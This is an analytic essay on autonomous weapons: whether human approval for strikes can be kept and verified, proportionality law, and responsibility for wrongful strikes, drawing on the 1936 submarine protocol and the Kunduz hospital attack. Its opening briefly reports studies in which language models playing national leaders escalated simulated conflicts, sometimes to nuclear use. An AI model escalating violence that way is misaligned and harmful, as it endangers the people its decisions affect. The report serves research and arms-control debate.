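Experiments with language models are less relevant. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes simulations in which models playing national decision-makers escalated conflicts, occasionally with nuclear weapons. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) also tests models in simulated nuclear crises. Both papers concern machines that make strategy, while the dispute about approval is mostly about machines that pick out targets such as a lorry or a radar.

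To include the escalation argument in the model, suppose accidents reduce a country's payoff by 1 if it alone removes approval, but by 4 if both countries do, with *g* and *l* still at 3. A country that removes approval alone gets 2 and its opponent gets −3. If both remove it, each gets −4. Each country would like to be the only one without approval, but neither should remove it once the other has. Strategists call this a game of chicken. It gives both countries a reason to remove approval early and announce that they will not restore it, so the danger of mutual escalation does not by itself produce restraint.

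### What happened to the submarine rules of 1936?

Countries have tried before to restrict a new weapon in a way that took away much of its advantage. Under the London protocol of 1936, a submarine could not sink a merchant ship until it had put the passengers, crew and ship's papers in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted. Lifeboats counted as safe only in suitable weather and close to land or another ship. The United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan signed the protocol, and Germany joined the same month. The UK government's *Procès-Verbal relating to the Rules of Submarine Warfare* lists many countries that followed in 1937.

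A submarine that followed these rules had to surface and give up its concealment, which merchant ships could exploit. Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio, and in October 1939 it announced that it had ordered them to ram submarines. That month Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded Germany's submarines, ordered them to attack all enemy merchant ships without warning. By January 1940 they were also sinking neutral ships without warning in some waters.

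The United States gave up the rules even faster. The American admiral in Asia ordered unrestricted submarine warfare two hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor began, according to Holland's *Execute Against Japan*, a review of Joel Holwitt's history of the decision. Less than three hours later, the chief of naval operations gave the order "Execute against Japan Unrestricted Air and Submarine Warfare", quoted in HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan*. American naval officers had been planning this before the war, so it was not retaliation for what Japanese submarines had done. In 1935 a lieutenant named Hyman Rickover had argued publicly that the rules were impractical and that navies would abandon them.

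The protocol did influence behaviour in peacetime. American submarine commanders trained under its rules, and many believed an enemy would hunt them down as criminals if they torpedoed merchant ships without warning, according to *Execute Against Japan* (Wisecup, 2010), another review of Holwitt's book. But abandoning those rules required only an order, because the submarines could already attack from underwater. Similarly, if a drone's requirement for human approval were a software setting, an order would be enough to turn that setting off.

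After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal did not convict Dönitz for attacking armed British merchant ships. It found that sinking neutral ships in his declared zones had violated the protocol, but did not base his sentence on this, partly because the British and American navies had fought in similar ways. The rule still applied despite the enemy's conduct, but that conduct made punishment much harder to justify. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs & Trade's *Proces-Verbale relating to the Rules of Submarine Warfare* still lists the protocol as in force.

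The precedent is discouraging for a rule that requires approval for every use of every weapon, including a ship's last defence against missiles. It is less relevant where approval takes one minute of the thirty available. Gubrud and Altmann give examples of restrictions that armies regularly respect without inspections, such as the bans on blinding lasers and on bullets that expand in the body, but armies can fight well without those weapons. Armies are more likely to keep following an approval rule during a war if it applies where seeking approval puts them at little disadvantage and makes exceptions where the disadvantage is large.

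### Armed groups

Armed groups must also obey IHL, but they can't join a treaty between states and are unlikely to admit inspectors. Hamas, Hezbollah and Islamic State had all used armed drones by 2017, according to Altmann and Sauer, who add that a terrorist group would not need a precise autonomous weapon. One that attacked anyone in a market would serve its purpose. Such a group would lose almost nothing from the accidents that restrain an army, so under the model it has no reason to keep human approval.

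Still, a government would gain little by dropping its own requirement for human approval in response. The group usually has no large force that the government must outpace, and it hides among civilians, which makes human judgement more valuable. Altmann and Sauer think their escalation scenario would not apply against an opponent without autonomous weapons. The threat is a reason to build better defences against drones and to control exports of complete weapons. Controls on parts would achieve less, because the cameras and small computers are ordinary commercial goods.

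### Why is human control so hard to verify?

Arms inspectors usually look for physical differences. Under a 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union had to destroy its SS-20 missiles but could keep the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz recount that inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. They argue that AI has no equivalent test, because researchers cannot yet explain a model's workings well enough to satisfy every expert.

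Even a perfect explanation would not be enough to verify human approval. The same drone can attack on a person's command or on its own, and the only difference may be a setting. Altmann points out that armed forces would consider software inspections far too intrusive, and that they could load a different version soon after the inspectors left. A ban on all armed drones would be much easier to verify, because inspectors could look for bomb bays and weapon mounts, but too many countries own such drones for a ban to be adopted.

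Gubrud and Altmann therefore propose to check attacks afterwards. Their scheme for remotely operated weapons works like this:

1. **Recording.** The control station stores what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands. The operator and commander each have a physical key that identifies them and that the weapon needs in order to work.
2. **Sealing.** A computer turns the record of each attack into a short code called a hash. Changing a single bit of the record would produce a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the record from the code.
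3. **Storing.** A "glass box", whose design is open to everyone, saves the hash with the time of the command. The country keeps the record itself.
4. **Matching.** The station sends the code to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately logs the time of firing and a hash of the weapon's own data. The command must come before the shot.
5. **Checking.** Inspectors from an international organisation collect the codes regularly. If they later question an attack, the country hands over the record, and they check that it still produces the same hash.

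With a common 256-bit hash, the chance that an altered record would match by luck is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. If the hash matched, inspectors could be practically certain that nobody had edited the record since it was sealed. The record would also show how long the operator looked at a target before approving it. Hundreds of two-second approvals in a unit's records would be strong evidence that its operators were not judging the targets.

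A matching hash cannot prove that the original record shows what really happened. A country could let the machine choose while an operator pressed the button on cue, or feed the station a staged video. Gubrud and Altmann accept that it is hard to prove which person gave a command, since people can lend or steal keys. They also say a thief who obtained the stored codes would learn nothing useful. That seems too optimistic, because the time stamps would reveal when and how often a country attacked.

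The scheme is also hard to apply to drones that destroy themselves when they attack. In Altmann's 2024 version, such a drone sends its data to the control station just before it strikes, and the station computes both hashes. This saves the evidence, but the inspectors lose the independent box on the weapon and must rely on equipment controlled by the country they are checking. A drone that loses its link after a person has locked it onto a target may be unable to send anything, and the missing data would look much like evidence of an illegal attack.

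Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible compared with the cost of developing and maintaining remotely operated weapons. That is plausible for a large reusable drone, but less so for one that costs $400. Ukraine built about 5,500 drones a day in 2024, and the original scheme would require every armed drone to be registered and periodically inspected.

### What could inspectors and inquiries establish?

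Altmann's newer version would let inspectors select attacks at random as well as investigate suspicious ones. If 1% of recorded attacks were illegal and inspectors could always tell from the record, checking 300 at random would give them a 95% chance of finding at least one illegal attack (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). But a country that wanted to cheat would use unregistered drones, which would not appear in the sample, so inspectors would have to find those by other means.

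Altmann suggests looking for reactions too fast for a person, or for more separate groups of drones than the country could plausibly have operators to control. Neither would be conclusive, since a fast reaction might come from a permitted defensive weapon, but either could justify a demand for records. Altmann and Sauer suggest that a blockchain, a shared record that is difficult to alter, might protect the stored codes. It could stop anyone from secretly deleting an entry, but it would not ensure that the entries were accurate.

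| Method | What it could establish | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting software | What the weapon could do that day | A new version loaded afterwards |
| Sealed records | That nobody changed the record of an attack | Staged records, unregistered weapons, careless approval |
| Visiting bases and exercises | Large undeclared forces or tests | Secret settings in permitted drones |
| Examining wreckage | Whether the weapon could receive commands | Software that the explosion destroyed |
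| Investigating an incident | What probably happened in one attack | Attacks that nobody reports |

Gubrud and Altmann argue that a powerful autonomous weapon would need extensive testing, which is hard to hide. This argument is less convincing today than it was in 2013, because a country at war can test its weapons in combat and much of the development can take place in simulation. But combat also leaves wreckage, which can reveal that a drone had no link to an operator, as in Zaporizhzhia.

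Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, expect that with records, inspections and national intelligence combined, no country will think cheating is worth the risk. That depends on the penalty for being caught. In the first version of the model, a country that cheats while its opponent complies gains 2. If the chance of exposure is 25%, cheating leaves the country worse off on average only if exposure makes it lose more than 8. A country that depends on foreign trade and allies might lose that much, but one already fighting for survival or living under heavy sanctions might not.

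Delay weakens the deterrent further. Altmann would let countries withhold their records until the information no longer mattered to the fighting, probably for some months and seldom for much more than a year. Armies are unlikely to accept earlier disclosure, because fresh records would reveal what their sensors can detect. A sealed record could help clear a country of a false accusation or expose a violation after the war, but it could rarely reassure a commander who has to judge during the fighting whether the enemy is complying.

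Governments could start with a more modest step than a ban. Altmann suggests that they seal records voluntarily and leave the codes with a trusted intermediary. Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, under which states would share information about how their armed forces deploy weapons that use machine learning. The agreement would not prove that anyone had kept human approval, but if a patrol drone fired across a border by mistake, its owner would have an established way to say so before the other side fired back. A sealed record might later help to show that the explanation was true.

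## Must a human weigh civilian harm in each attack?

A sealed record can show that a person approved an attack, but not that the attack was lawful. For the attack to be lawful, the attacker must also have had good reason to expect that the harm to civilians would not be excessive compared with what the attack would achieve. When a weapon finds its own targets, it is hard to say who makes that judgement, and when.

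### What does the rule forbid?

Additional Protocol I includes the rule of proportionality in attack twice. Article 51(5)(b) lists disproportionate attacks among the indiscriminate attacks it prohibits, and Article 57 requires those who plan or decide upon attacks to refrain from launching disproportionate ones. The rule is also customary law, according to *Proportionality*, a reference page from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE. It therefore binds the United States and Israel, which have not joined the Protocol. The rule applies only to attacks on lawful targets, because no military advantage can justify an attack aimed at civilians.

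The attacker must weigh the combined civilian harm, including deaths, injuries and damage to civilian property. All reasonably foreseeable harm counts, and in the ICRC's view, no limit of time or distance applies. If bombing a power station that supplies an army base would foreseeably stop a hospital's ventilators the next day, the resulting deaths count.

The advantage has to be military, concrete and direct. ICRC's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, a report on an expert meeting, collects the main readings of these words. The British military manual requires a gain that is identifiable and quantifiable, "not some pious hope" of long-term improvement. Lowering civilian morale does not count, nor do purely political or economic gains. Lawyers disagree about which other gains count. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol counts only gaining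 ground and destroying or weakening enemy forces, while others include anything that directly helps one's own operations or hinders the enemy's.

Because the law refers to the advantage "anticipated", the attacker must also consider how likely the attack is to succeed. In the Gotovina case, prosecutors at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia argued that a target's value should be judged in light of how likely the attack is to destroy or neutralise it. On that view, a missile strike with a one-in-four chance of destroying a headquarters would justify much less civilian harm than a strike certain to destroy it.

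Attackers may sometimes assess several strikes together. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies bombed bridges, fuel dumps and airfields in the Pas de Calais, mainly to deceive the Germans about where they would land. The military advantage came largely from the deception as a whole rather than from destroying any one bridge. The ICRC accepts this reasoning within limits. If autonomous weapons attack radars as part of one operation against an air-defence system, the commander may consider what each strike contributes to that operation. If the strikes have no such connection, the commander has to justify each one separately.

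Neither article defines "excessive" or gives a ratio of civilian deaths to military gain, but some cases are clear. In the trial of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the tribunal considered the shelling of a football tournament in Dobrinja, a suburb of Sarajevo. Although a significant number of soldiers were there, most of the judges held that anyone attacking a crowd of about 200 people, including many children, would clearly expect excessive civilian harm.

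Article 57 also requires attackers to take all feasible precautions and to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. When several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military circumstances. An attacker cannot avoid the duty to take a precaution by choosing a weapon that acts too fast for anyone to stop. The ICRC thinks the law may require a slower weapon if using it is feasible and would let a person intervene and spare civilians.

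### Whose expectation counts?

The test depends on what attackers could expect, because they have to decide before they know the result. In 2000 a committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia suggested asking how a "reasonable military commander" would have compared the harm with the advantage. The judges in the Galić case asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. An honest belief is therefore not enough if the attacker was careless in forming it.

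In September 2009 a German colonel, Georg Klein, ordered an air strike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked near Kunduz in Afghanistan. The bombs killed scores of people, many of them civilians. German federal prosecutors closed their investigation in April 2010 after finding that an informant's reports had led Klein to believe that only insurgents were at the tankers. Conversely, a commander who expects an attack to massacre civilians and launches it anyway breaks the proportionality rule, even if the bomb fails to explode and nobody is hurt.

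Singapore applied the same principle to autonomous weapons in September 2026. According to the United Nations transcript, it said that the legal standard is prospective and does not demand perfect prediction. But a reasonable commander would want to know more about such a weapon than its intended targets, including whether it can detect people indoors and what it does after another weapon has already hit the target. If tests have shown that it cannot tell a working tank from a wreck, strikes on wrecks are foreseeable, even though nobody can predict which strikes will hit one.

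### What can software estimate?

Armed forces predict civilian harm through collateral damage estimation. In outline, analysts mark where the weapon should land and draw a circle around the area in which the explosion could hurt people. They list the civilian buildings inside the circle, estimate how many people are in each at that hour, and work out what share of them the explosion would kill or injure. If the result is too high, they try a smaller warhead, a different angle or another time of day, and calculate again.

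Suppose a rocket launcher stands beside a workshop with 20 people in it by day and two at night. A large bomb would kill a quarter of the people inside, and a small one would kill a twentieth. The expected numbers of deaths are as follows.

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Large bomb | 5 | 0.5 |
| Small bomb | 1 | 0.1 |

Software can do these sums in moments and compare far more options than a person could, which would help an army take the precautions that Article 57 requires. But the figures depend on assumptions about who is in the building. If families have taken shelter in the workshop, the night-time estimate could be far too low. An average also does not show how bad the worst outcome could be, since 0.1 expected deaths could mean a 10% chance of killing one person or a 0.2% chance of killing 50.

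No such calculation establishes whether one death is excessive, because that depends on what the launcher would otherwise do. If it is about to fire on a town, destroying the launcher could save many lives, but if it has run out of rockets and cannot get more, the advantage of destroying it may be small. Civilian deaths and military advantage also have no common unit. Developers could not easily train a machine on correct answers, because courts have decided few cases and commanders rarely publish their reasoning.

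Sari reports near-universal agreement that proportionality is among the hardest rules to apply, and that AI cannot yet make the judgements of context and value the rule requires. A language model can write a plausible assessment of a strike, but there is no agreed standard for grading it.

Commanders often use harm estimates to decide who must approve a strike. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American air commanders needed approval from Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. That July, the New York Times reported that they had proposed more than 50 such strikes and received approval for all of them. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), Israeli thresholds in Gaza reportedly permitted up to 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a low-ranking member of Hamas and substantially more for a senior commander.

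These thresholds are policy and do not define what is lawful. A strike that will probably kill one civilian is unlawful if the target has little military value, while one that will probably kill 40 could in principle be lawful. Several experts at the ICRC meeting thought that policies might protect civilians better than the law alone because they can be stricter. Others pointed out that policy can change, whereas the legal rule binds everyone in every armed conflict.

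When an officer approves each strike, a threshold for civilian harm only determines how senior that officer must be, and the officer still has to weigh the harm against the military advantage. If engineers build the same threshold into an autonomous weapon, the weapon can carry out every strike below it without anyone weighing harm against advantage.

### The disabled vehicle

Suppose enemy armoured vehicles are advancing through farmland towards an infantry company. The company's commander sends ten autonomous weapons to attack them. The weapons can recognise armoured vehicles and estimate how many people are in nearby buildings, and the commander lets them attack if the expected number of civilian deaths is no more than two. Assume that two civilian deaths would not be excessive if the attack destroyed a vehicle about to fire on the company.

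An autonomous weapon hits an armoured vehicle beside a farmhouse, leaving the vehicle unable to move or fire. Ten minutes later, another weapon finds the same vehicle, estimates that an attack would kill two civilians, which is within the cap, and attacks.

| State of the vehicle | Advantage of destroying it | Expected deaths | Within the cap? | Lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing and able to fire | High | 2 | Yes | Yes, by assumption |
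| Out of action, but the enemy could repair it within weeks | Slight | 2 | Yes | Almost certainly not, because the harm is excessive |
| Burnt out | None | 2 | Yes | No, because it is no longer a military objective |

The attack on the burnt-out vehicle is unlawful regardless of proportionality. An object is a military objective only if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time, so the ICRC concludes that the law prohibits attacking an object that no longer offers one. The repairable vehicle may still be a military objective, but destroying it achieves too little to justify two deaths.

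The cap fails because it keeps every strike proportionate only if it is low enough for the vehicle that offers the least military advantage among those the weapon might attack. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the commander could measure advantage as a number *A* and would accept at most *kA* civilian deaths for it. The cap can then be no higher than *k* times the smallest *A* among those vehicles. With *k* = 2, a working vehicle (*A* = 1) justifies two deaths, a repairable one (*A* = 0.05) justifies 0.1, and a wreck (*A* = 0) justifies none, so the cap must be zero if the weapon might attack wrecks.

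Strikes on disabled vehicles can be common. Suppose the ten weapons attack ten vehicles one after another and cannot recognise a wreck. Each weapon picks a vehicle at random and hits it. The chance that a particular vehicle is never hit is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. On average, the weapons disable about 6.5 vehicles and waste about 3.5 strikes on vehicles that were already disabled.

The ICRC requires commanders to ensure that every possible strike will comply with the law, so by that standard this attack cannot be justified as proportionate on average, even though nearly two-thirds of the strikes hit working vehicles. That seems right, at least where a different weapon or setting could have avoided the strikes on wrecks. Pilots can also bomb a wreck by mistake without breaking the law, but a careful pilot has looked at the vehicle first, whereas this commander knew that the weapons could not tell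 wrecks from working vehicles.

### Would stricter limits solve the problem?

With a cap of zero, the weapon would not attack the vehicle beside the farmhouse. It would attack only when the expected harm to civilians and their property was zero, so there would be nothing to weigh against the military advantage. But the law permits some incidental harm, so the cap would also forbid many lawful attacks. An enemy could protect working vehicles by parking them beside houses, even though the Protocol forbids using civilians as shields. Sari adds that avoiding all damage to civilian objects is harder than avoiding harm to people. On farmland, for example, almost any explosion might damage a wall or a barn.

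An estimate of zero civilian harm can also be wrong, because a weapon whose sensors cannot detect people inside the farmhouse may treat it as empty. The cap also does not stop the weapon from hitting a wreck in an open field. That usually just wastes ammunition, but it could kill wounded crew members, whom the law protects from attack.

Narrower target types help only if they exclude disabled vehicles. The ICRC's proposal to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature would not exclude them, because a wrecked tank still looks like a tank. A better target profile would depend on what makes the object useful to the enemy at that moment. The Harpy comes close, because it attacks radars only while they are transmitting, which shows that they still work.

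The commander could require that an armoured vehicle be moving before the weapon attacks it. This would exclude most wrecks, but it would also exclude tanks waiting in ambush and still include a wreck under tow. Heat is a worse guide, because a burning vehicle may be hotter than a working one. No profile of the vehicle can capture changes in the wider battle. If the infantry company has already withdrawn, destroying a tank advancing on the company's old position may achieve much less than before, although the tank looks the same.

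Renewed approval can deal with both problems. The weapon would send a picture and hold its fire until a person had compared the harm with what the strike would now achieve. Sari considers this possible but says it would almost certainly slow the attack. It also requires a communications link. The person would need the right information too. If the screen showed only an estimate of two deaths and a limit of two, the person would repeat the machine's mistake.

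Norway's proposal to require fresh authorisation after a set number of strikes would take less time than having a human weigh civilian harm in each attack. It would let the commander review the battle periodically, but the weapons could still hit wrecks between reviews.

A sensible combination would let the weapons attack moving vehicles well away from buildings and people, and require a person's approval for any other attack. This would slow the operation mainly near the farmhouses, where there is the most potential civilian harm to weigh.

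### Can a person delegate the judgement?

UNIDIR's *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* lists legal questions about 43 battlefield scenarios for governments to answer. Their answers on proportionality would differ, partly because of the wording of Article 57. Its main duties fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which sounds like people. But under the same article, an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if a problem becomes apparent, and the text doesn't specify who must notice the problem or cancel the attack.

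The ICRC holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this to a machine, although machines may carry out technical tasks. According to the Lieber Institute, the United States partly agrees, arguing that existing law already requires human judgement in assessing proportionality. Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti, whom Sari cites, go further and argue that automated systems cannot exercise the discretion the law requires, which would make every autonomous weapon unlawful.

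Others think a person can make the judgement beforehand. The international lawyer Marco Sassòli would allow planners to be far from the attack in time and place, provided they define the parameters and ensure that the machine has the information to apply them. In a 2020 book that Sari also cites, Daniele Amoroso accepts a proportionality calculation made at the planning stage only for weapons that do not loiter and that carry out deliberate, preplanned attacks.

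Britain's position in Geneva also leaves room for a person to make the judgement in advance and a machine to apply it. According to the United Nations transcript, the British delegate said that Article 57 requires judgements about expected effects and anticipated advantage, and that armed forces put these into practice by controlling the weapon and how and where they use it. She warned against focusing too narrowly on a single point in a weapon's life.

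Israel wants rules about outcomes rather than decision-making, which would allow machines a larger role, and several scholars think existing law already permits such a role. William Boothby, a former British air force lawyer, considers Article 57(2) "agnostic" about whether a human takes the precautions. JURIST's commentary *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* reports that Tim McFarland sees no rule that necessarily precludes some reliance on machines, but it places such views outside prevailing opinion. Boothby also wrote in 2016 that machines deciding on attacks were unlikely to comply with the law for the foreseeable future, except in unusual places without civilians.

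Boothby's reading of the text is plausible, but Israel's emphasis on outcomes does not fit the proportionality rule. Whether an attack was lawful depends on what a reasonable attacker would have expected, not on how many civilians died. A person or machine therefore has to estimate the civilian harm beforehand and compare it with the expected military advantage. Israel could reply that a machine may do this if it performs as well as a reasonable commander, and the text might permit that. But the commander would still need good grounds for trusting the machine, and without an agreed standard for "excessive" it is unclear what test the machine would have to pass.

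Sari objects to judgement in advance, arguing that the rule applies only once the weapon has chosen a target, because nobody can fully assess the harm before then. The ICRC instead treats each strike as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. This disagreement matters less if the commander has set limits tight enough that even the worst possible strike would be lawful, because the commander then does not need to know which strike will occur. The commander can test this by checking that the greatest harm any strike might cause would be acceptable for the least advantage any strike might bring.

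Weapons that attack only transmitting radars in an empty desert can pass this test, and so can a ship's guns firing at missiles far from civilian traffic. The ten weapons among the farmhouses fail it because they might kill two people to destroy a wreck. After one of them finds a target, a person must weigh the harm again before it attacks.

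## Can the chain of command hold someone responsible?

Suppose nobody weighs the harm again, and one of those weapons kills two people in a farmhouse while destroying a wreck. Control might have prevented the deaths, whereas responsibility means that somebody may afterwards have to explain the strike, compensate the relatives or accept punishment.

The people held responsible for a strike are not always those who had control over it. A defence minister may resign over a strike that no minister could have stopped, while nobody ever identifies the engineer whose careless work caused it. Trabucco, writing for the Modern War Institute, mentions the problem of "many hands", in which so many people help to create an autonomous weapon that it is hard to decide who should answer for a failure. In Geneva in March 2026, Stop Killer Robots said that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful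 human control. That is true of blame, because it is unfair to punish people for something they could not influence. But a government can still investigate a strike that nobody properly controlled, and pay for the damage.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that there may be nobody to blame for what an autonomous weapon does. He imagines an aircraft run by a sophisticated AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The machine has made no error. It may have calculated, for instance, that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A person who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when a machine does it.

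Sparrow doubts that the programmers can be held responsible. If they warned the buyer that the machine might attack the wrong people, the buyer has accepted that risk. A machine that learns from experience may also make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commanding officer seems a better candidate, because officers already answer for artillery shells that land in the wrong place, but Sparrow argues that the more the machine really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the officer. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that people took seriously, and then sending it to war would be no better than sending a soldier.

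Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for each death, because fighting without that responsibility treats the enemy like vermin. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not fully control them but too young to bear full responsibility. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

Sparrow's argument concerns machines that form and revise their own goals. He accepts that existing autonomous weapons are more like other long-range weapons that may go astray. The weapon that hit the wreck only applied a target profile and a limit on civilian deaths that people had set, so his argument does not apply to it. But the argument may apply to some decision-support systems. He asks whether a fighter pilot is still responsible for destroying a target that an AI has wrongly marked as hostile.

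Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, reject the comparison with child soldiers. Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, is plainly responsible for killings by the children he abducted and armed. It is negligent to give a dangerous task to someone who is not competent to do it, even if they are nearly competent. They think the same applies to officers and politicians who field a nearly autonomous weapon. This seems a convincing answer to Sparrow when the weapon was likely to do wrong, but a weaker one when careful testing gave everyone good reason to trust it.

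For those cases, Simpson and Müller describe a smaller gap, in which somebody is responsible but nobody deserves blame. They compare weapons to bridges and medicines. If engineers build a bridge to a proper standard and a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, the deaths are nobody's fault. A drug company remains responsible for a medicine's side effects, but it may deserve no blame if they are as rare as regulators require. Simpson and Müller call the required reliability a "tolerance level" and want governments to set one for autonomous weapons.

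It would be hard to tell from one strike whether a weapon meets such a standard. Suppose regulators tolerate one wrongful strike in 1,000. A weapon that exactly meets this standard has about a 10% chance of at least one wrongful strike in its first 100 (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰), so a single wrongful strike does not prove negligence. Testers would need about 3,000 strikes without a wrongful one to be 95% confident that the weapon met the standard. The people at risk are mostly foreign civilians, who have no vote on what counts as tolerable.

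### What must a prosecutor prove?

Responsibility is easiest to establish when a person uses an autonomous weapon to commit a crime. An officer who programs it to target ambulances is as guilty as one who shoots at them. Mistakes are much harder to prosecute because the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, normally requires intent and knowledge. Knowingly taking an unjustified risk is generally not enough, which a doctoral thesis by Kolomeitz (2023) calls the statute's "banishment of recklessness".

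Under Article 30 of the statute, people also intend a result if they know it will occur "in the ordinary course of events", which judges have read as virtual certainty. This could matter for weapons with known error rates. Suppose a commander orders 50 strikes, knowing that each has a 10% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle. The chance that at least one strike will do so is 99.5%. A prosecutor would stress the 99.5% and the defence the 10%, and it is unclear which argument a court would accept. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a lower standard in the Galić case, holding that a "wilful" attack on civilians could include a reckless one, but not a negligent one.

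Commanders can also be guilty because they failed to act. Trials after the Second World War established this doctrine of command responsibility, and Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I later included it. The ICRC's *Command Responsibility and Failure to Act* sets out what a prosecutor has to show:

- The commander had effective control over the subordinates, meaning the material ability to prevent or punish their crimes. Formal rank is not decisive.
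- The commander knew, or had reason to know, that they were committing crimes or were about to.
- The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within his or her power to prevent the crimes or punish those who committed them.

Article 86 covers commanders who had information that should have enabled them to conclude that a subordinate was committing or going to commit a breach. Article 28 of the Rome Statute goes a little further and covers military commanders who "should have known" in the circumstances. Neither rule makes commanders automatically guilty of whatever their forces do.

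The case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia committed crimes in the Central African Republic, shows how hard it can be to convict a commander. The International Criminal Court convicted him in 2016, but a majority of the appeal judges acquitted him in 2018. They found, among other things, that the trial judges had not properly considered how difficult it was for a commander to investigate troops in another country.

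### Why is a machine not a subordinate?

Command responsibility is hard to apply to autonomous weapons, although they resemble troops in that a commander sends them out and cannot watch everything they do. Article 86 applies to a breach "committed by a subordinate", and Article 28 to crimes committed by "forces". A machine has no intent and commits no crime, so a prosecutor first has to find a person who did. If the operator made an honest mistake, there may be no crime for which the commander could share responsibility.

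Commanders also know different things about weapons than about troops. An officer who learns that a platoon is planning to kill prisoners can arrest its leaders. With a weapon, the officer is more likely to know of a risk than of an impending crime, for example that it confuses lorries with rocket launchers in fog. The duty to punish also has no equivalent, because punishment cannot deter a machine.

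A court could stretch the word "forces" to include machines, but it would still have to find that the machines had committed a crime. Changing the law would be more straightforward. *New Court, Same Division*, an article about the Bemba case, argues that a commander's failure in command should be a separate offence, rather than a way of being guilty of the subordinates' crimes. Legislators could adapt this idea by making it an offence to field or launch an autonomous weapon with reckless disregard for its known defects. Officers would then be punished for their own conduct, without a court having to find that the machine committed a crime.

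Existing law offers a partial basis for holding someone responsible. The first paragraph of Article 86 requires states to suppress breaches that result from "a failure to act when under a duty to do so". It does not mention subordinates, so it could cover an officer who skipped feasible precautions before launching a weapon. But it lets states deal with less serious breaches through discipline rather than criminal trials.

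Military discipline can punish negligence that is not a war crime. An army can reprimand an officer or end a career without proving intent, although it is then judging its own members. A state can also be responsible when no individual is guilty. Under Article 91 of the Protocol, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. A government therefore could not avoid responsibility by blaming the software its soldiers used. Victims' main difficulty is usually finding a court that will hear them.

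### The Kunduz hospital

An American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, shows how these routes work when people make every decision. On 3 October 2015 an AC-130 gunship, a crewed aircraft with heavy guns, was supporting American special forces who were helping Afghan troops retake the city from the Taliban. The Afghans planned to go to a government compound they believed the Taliban held. The gunship instead fired on the hospital, about 400 metres away. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) describes a sequence of small failures.

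The gunship took off 69 minutes early, without the usual information, and one of its communications systems failed on the way. Headquarters had emailed the hospital's location to the aircraft, but the message did not arrive. When the crew entered the coordinates of the Afghan target, they saw a field. They searched nearby and saw a large compound, which was the hospital. A controller on the ground, who passed on the ground commander's orders, confirmed that it was the target, although neither man could see it.

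Later the aircraft moved, and this time the same coordinates led the crew to the correct compound. They asked for a description, and the controller told them to look for a walled compound with several buildings and an arched gate. The hospital matched this well enough. According to KIOS (2015), General John Campbell, the American commander in Afghanistan, said the crew had become "fixated on the physical description".

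The crew watched the hospital for 68 minutes and saw no hostile acts. They opened fire at 2:08 a.m. Hospital staff began to alert officials at 2:19, but the attack lasted until 2:38. After a call from the hospital, one headquarters asked the crew about their target but did not tell them to stop, and they kept firing for another eight minutes. The investigators counted 30 deaths. Doctors Without Borders, which ran the hospital, later counted 42, including 14 of its own staff.

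| | Did they know where the gunship was aiming? | Did they know where the hospital was? |
|---|---|---|
| Aircrew | Yes | No, because the email never arrived |
| Ground commander | No | No, although soldiers under his command had its location |
| Headquarters | The crew sent the coordinates one minute before firing, but nobody plotted them | Yes |

Any of them could have stopped the attack, but nobody connected the gunship's target with the hospital's entry on the American list of places not to attack. The hospital had been on that list for almost a year, and at least 35 people had received its location by email. Software could have compared the gunship's aim with the list in a moment. The Americans later began loading the list into aircraft systems before take-off, so a modest amount of extra automation would probably have saved the hospital.

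### What did a human chain of command deliver?

The investigation produced a detailed explanation. Investigators interviewed more than 65 witnesses and had the aircraft's video and radio recordings. They found that both the ground commander and the aircraft commander had "a duty to know" that the compound was protected, and the means to find out. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leadership Failures at Many Levels*, the investigators considered it unreasonable to think that either the hospital or the intended target was a lawful military objective. The attack would therefore have been unlawful even if the aircraft had hit the intended building.

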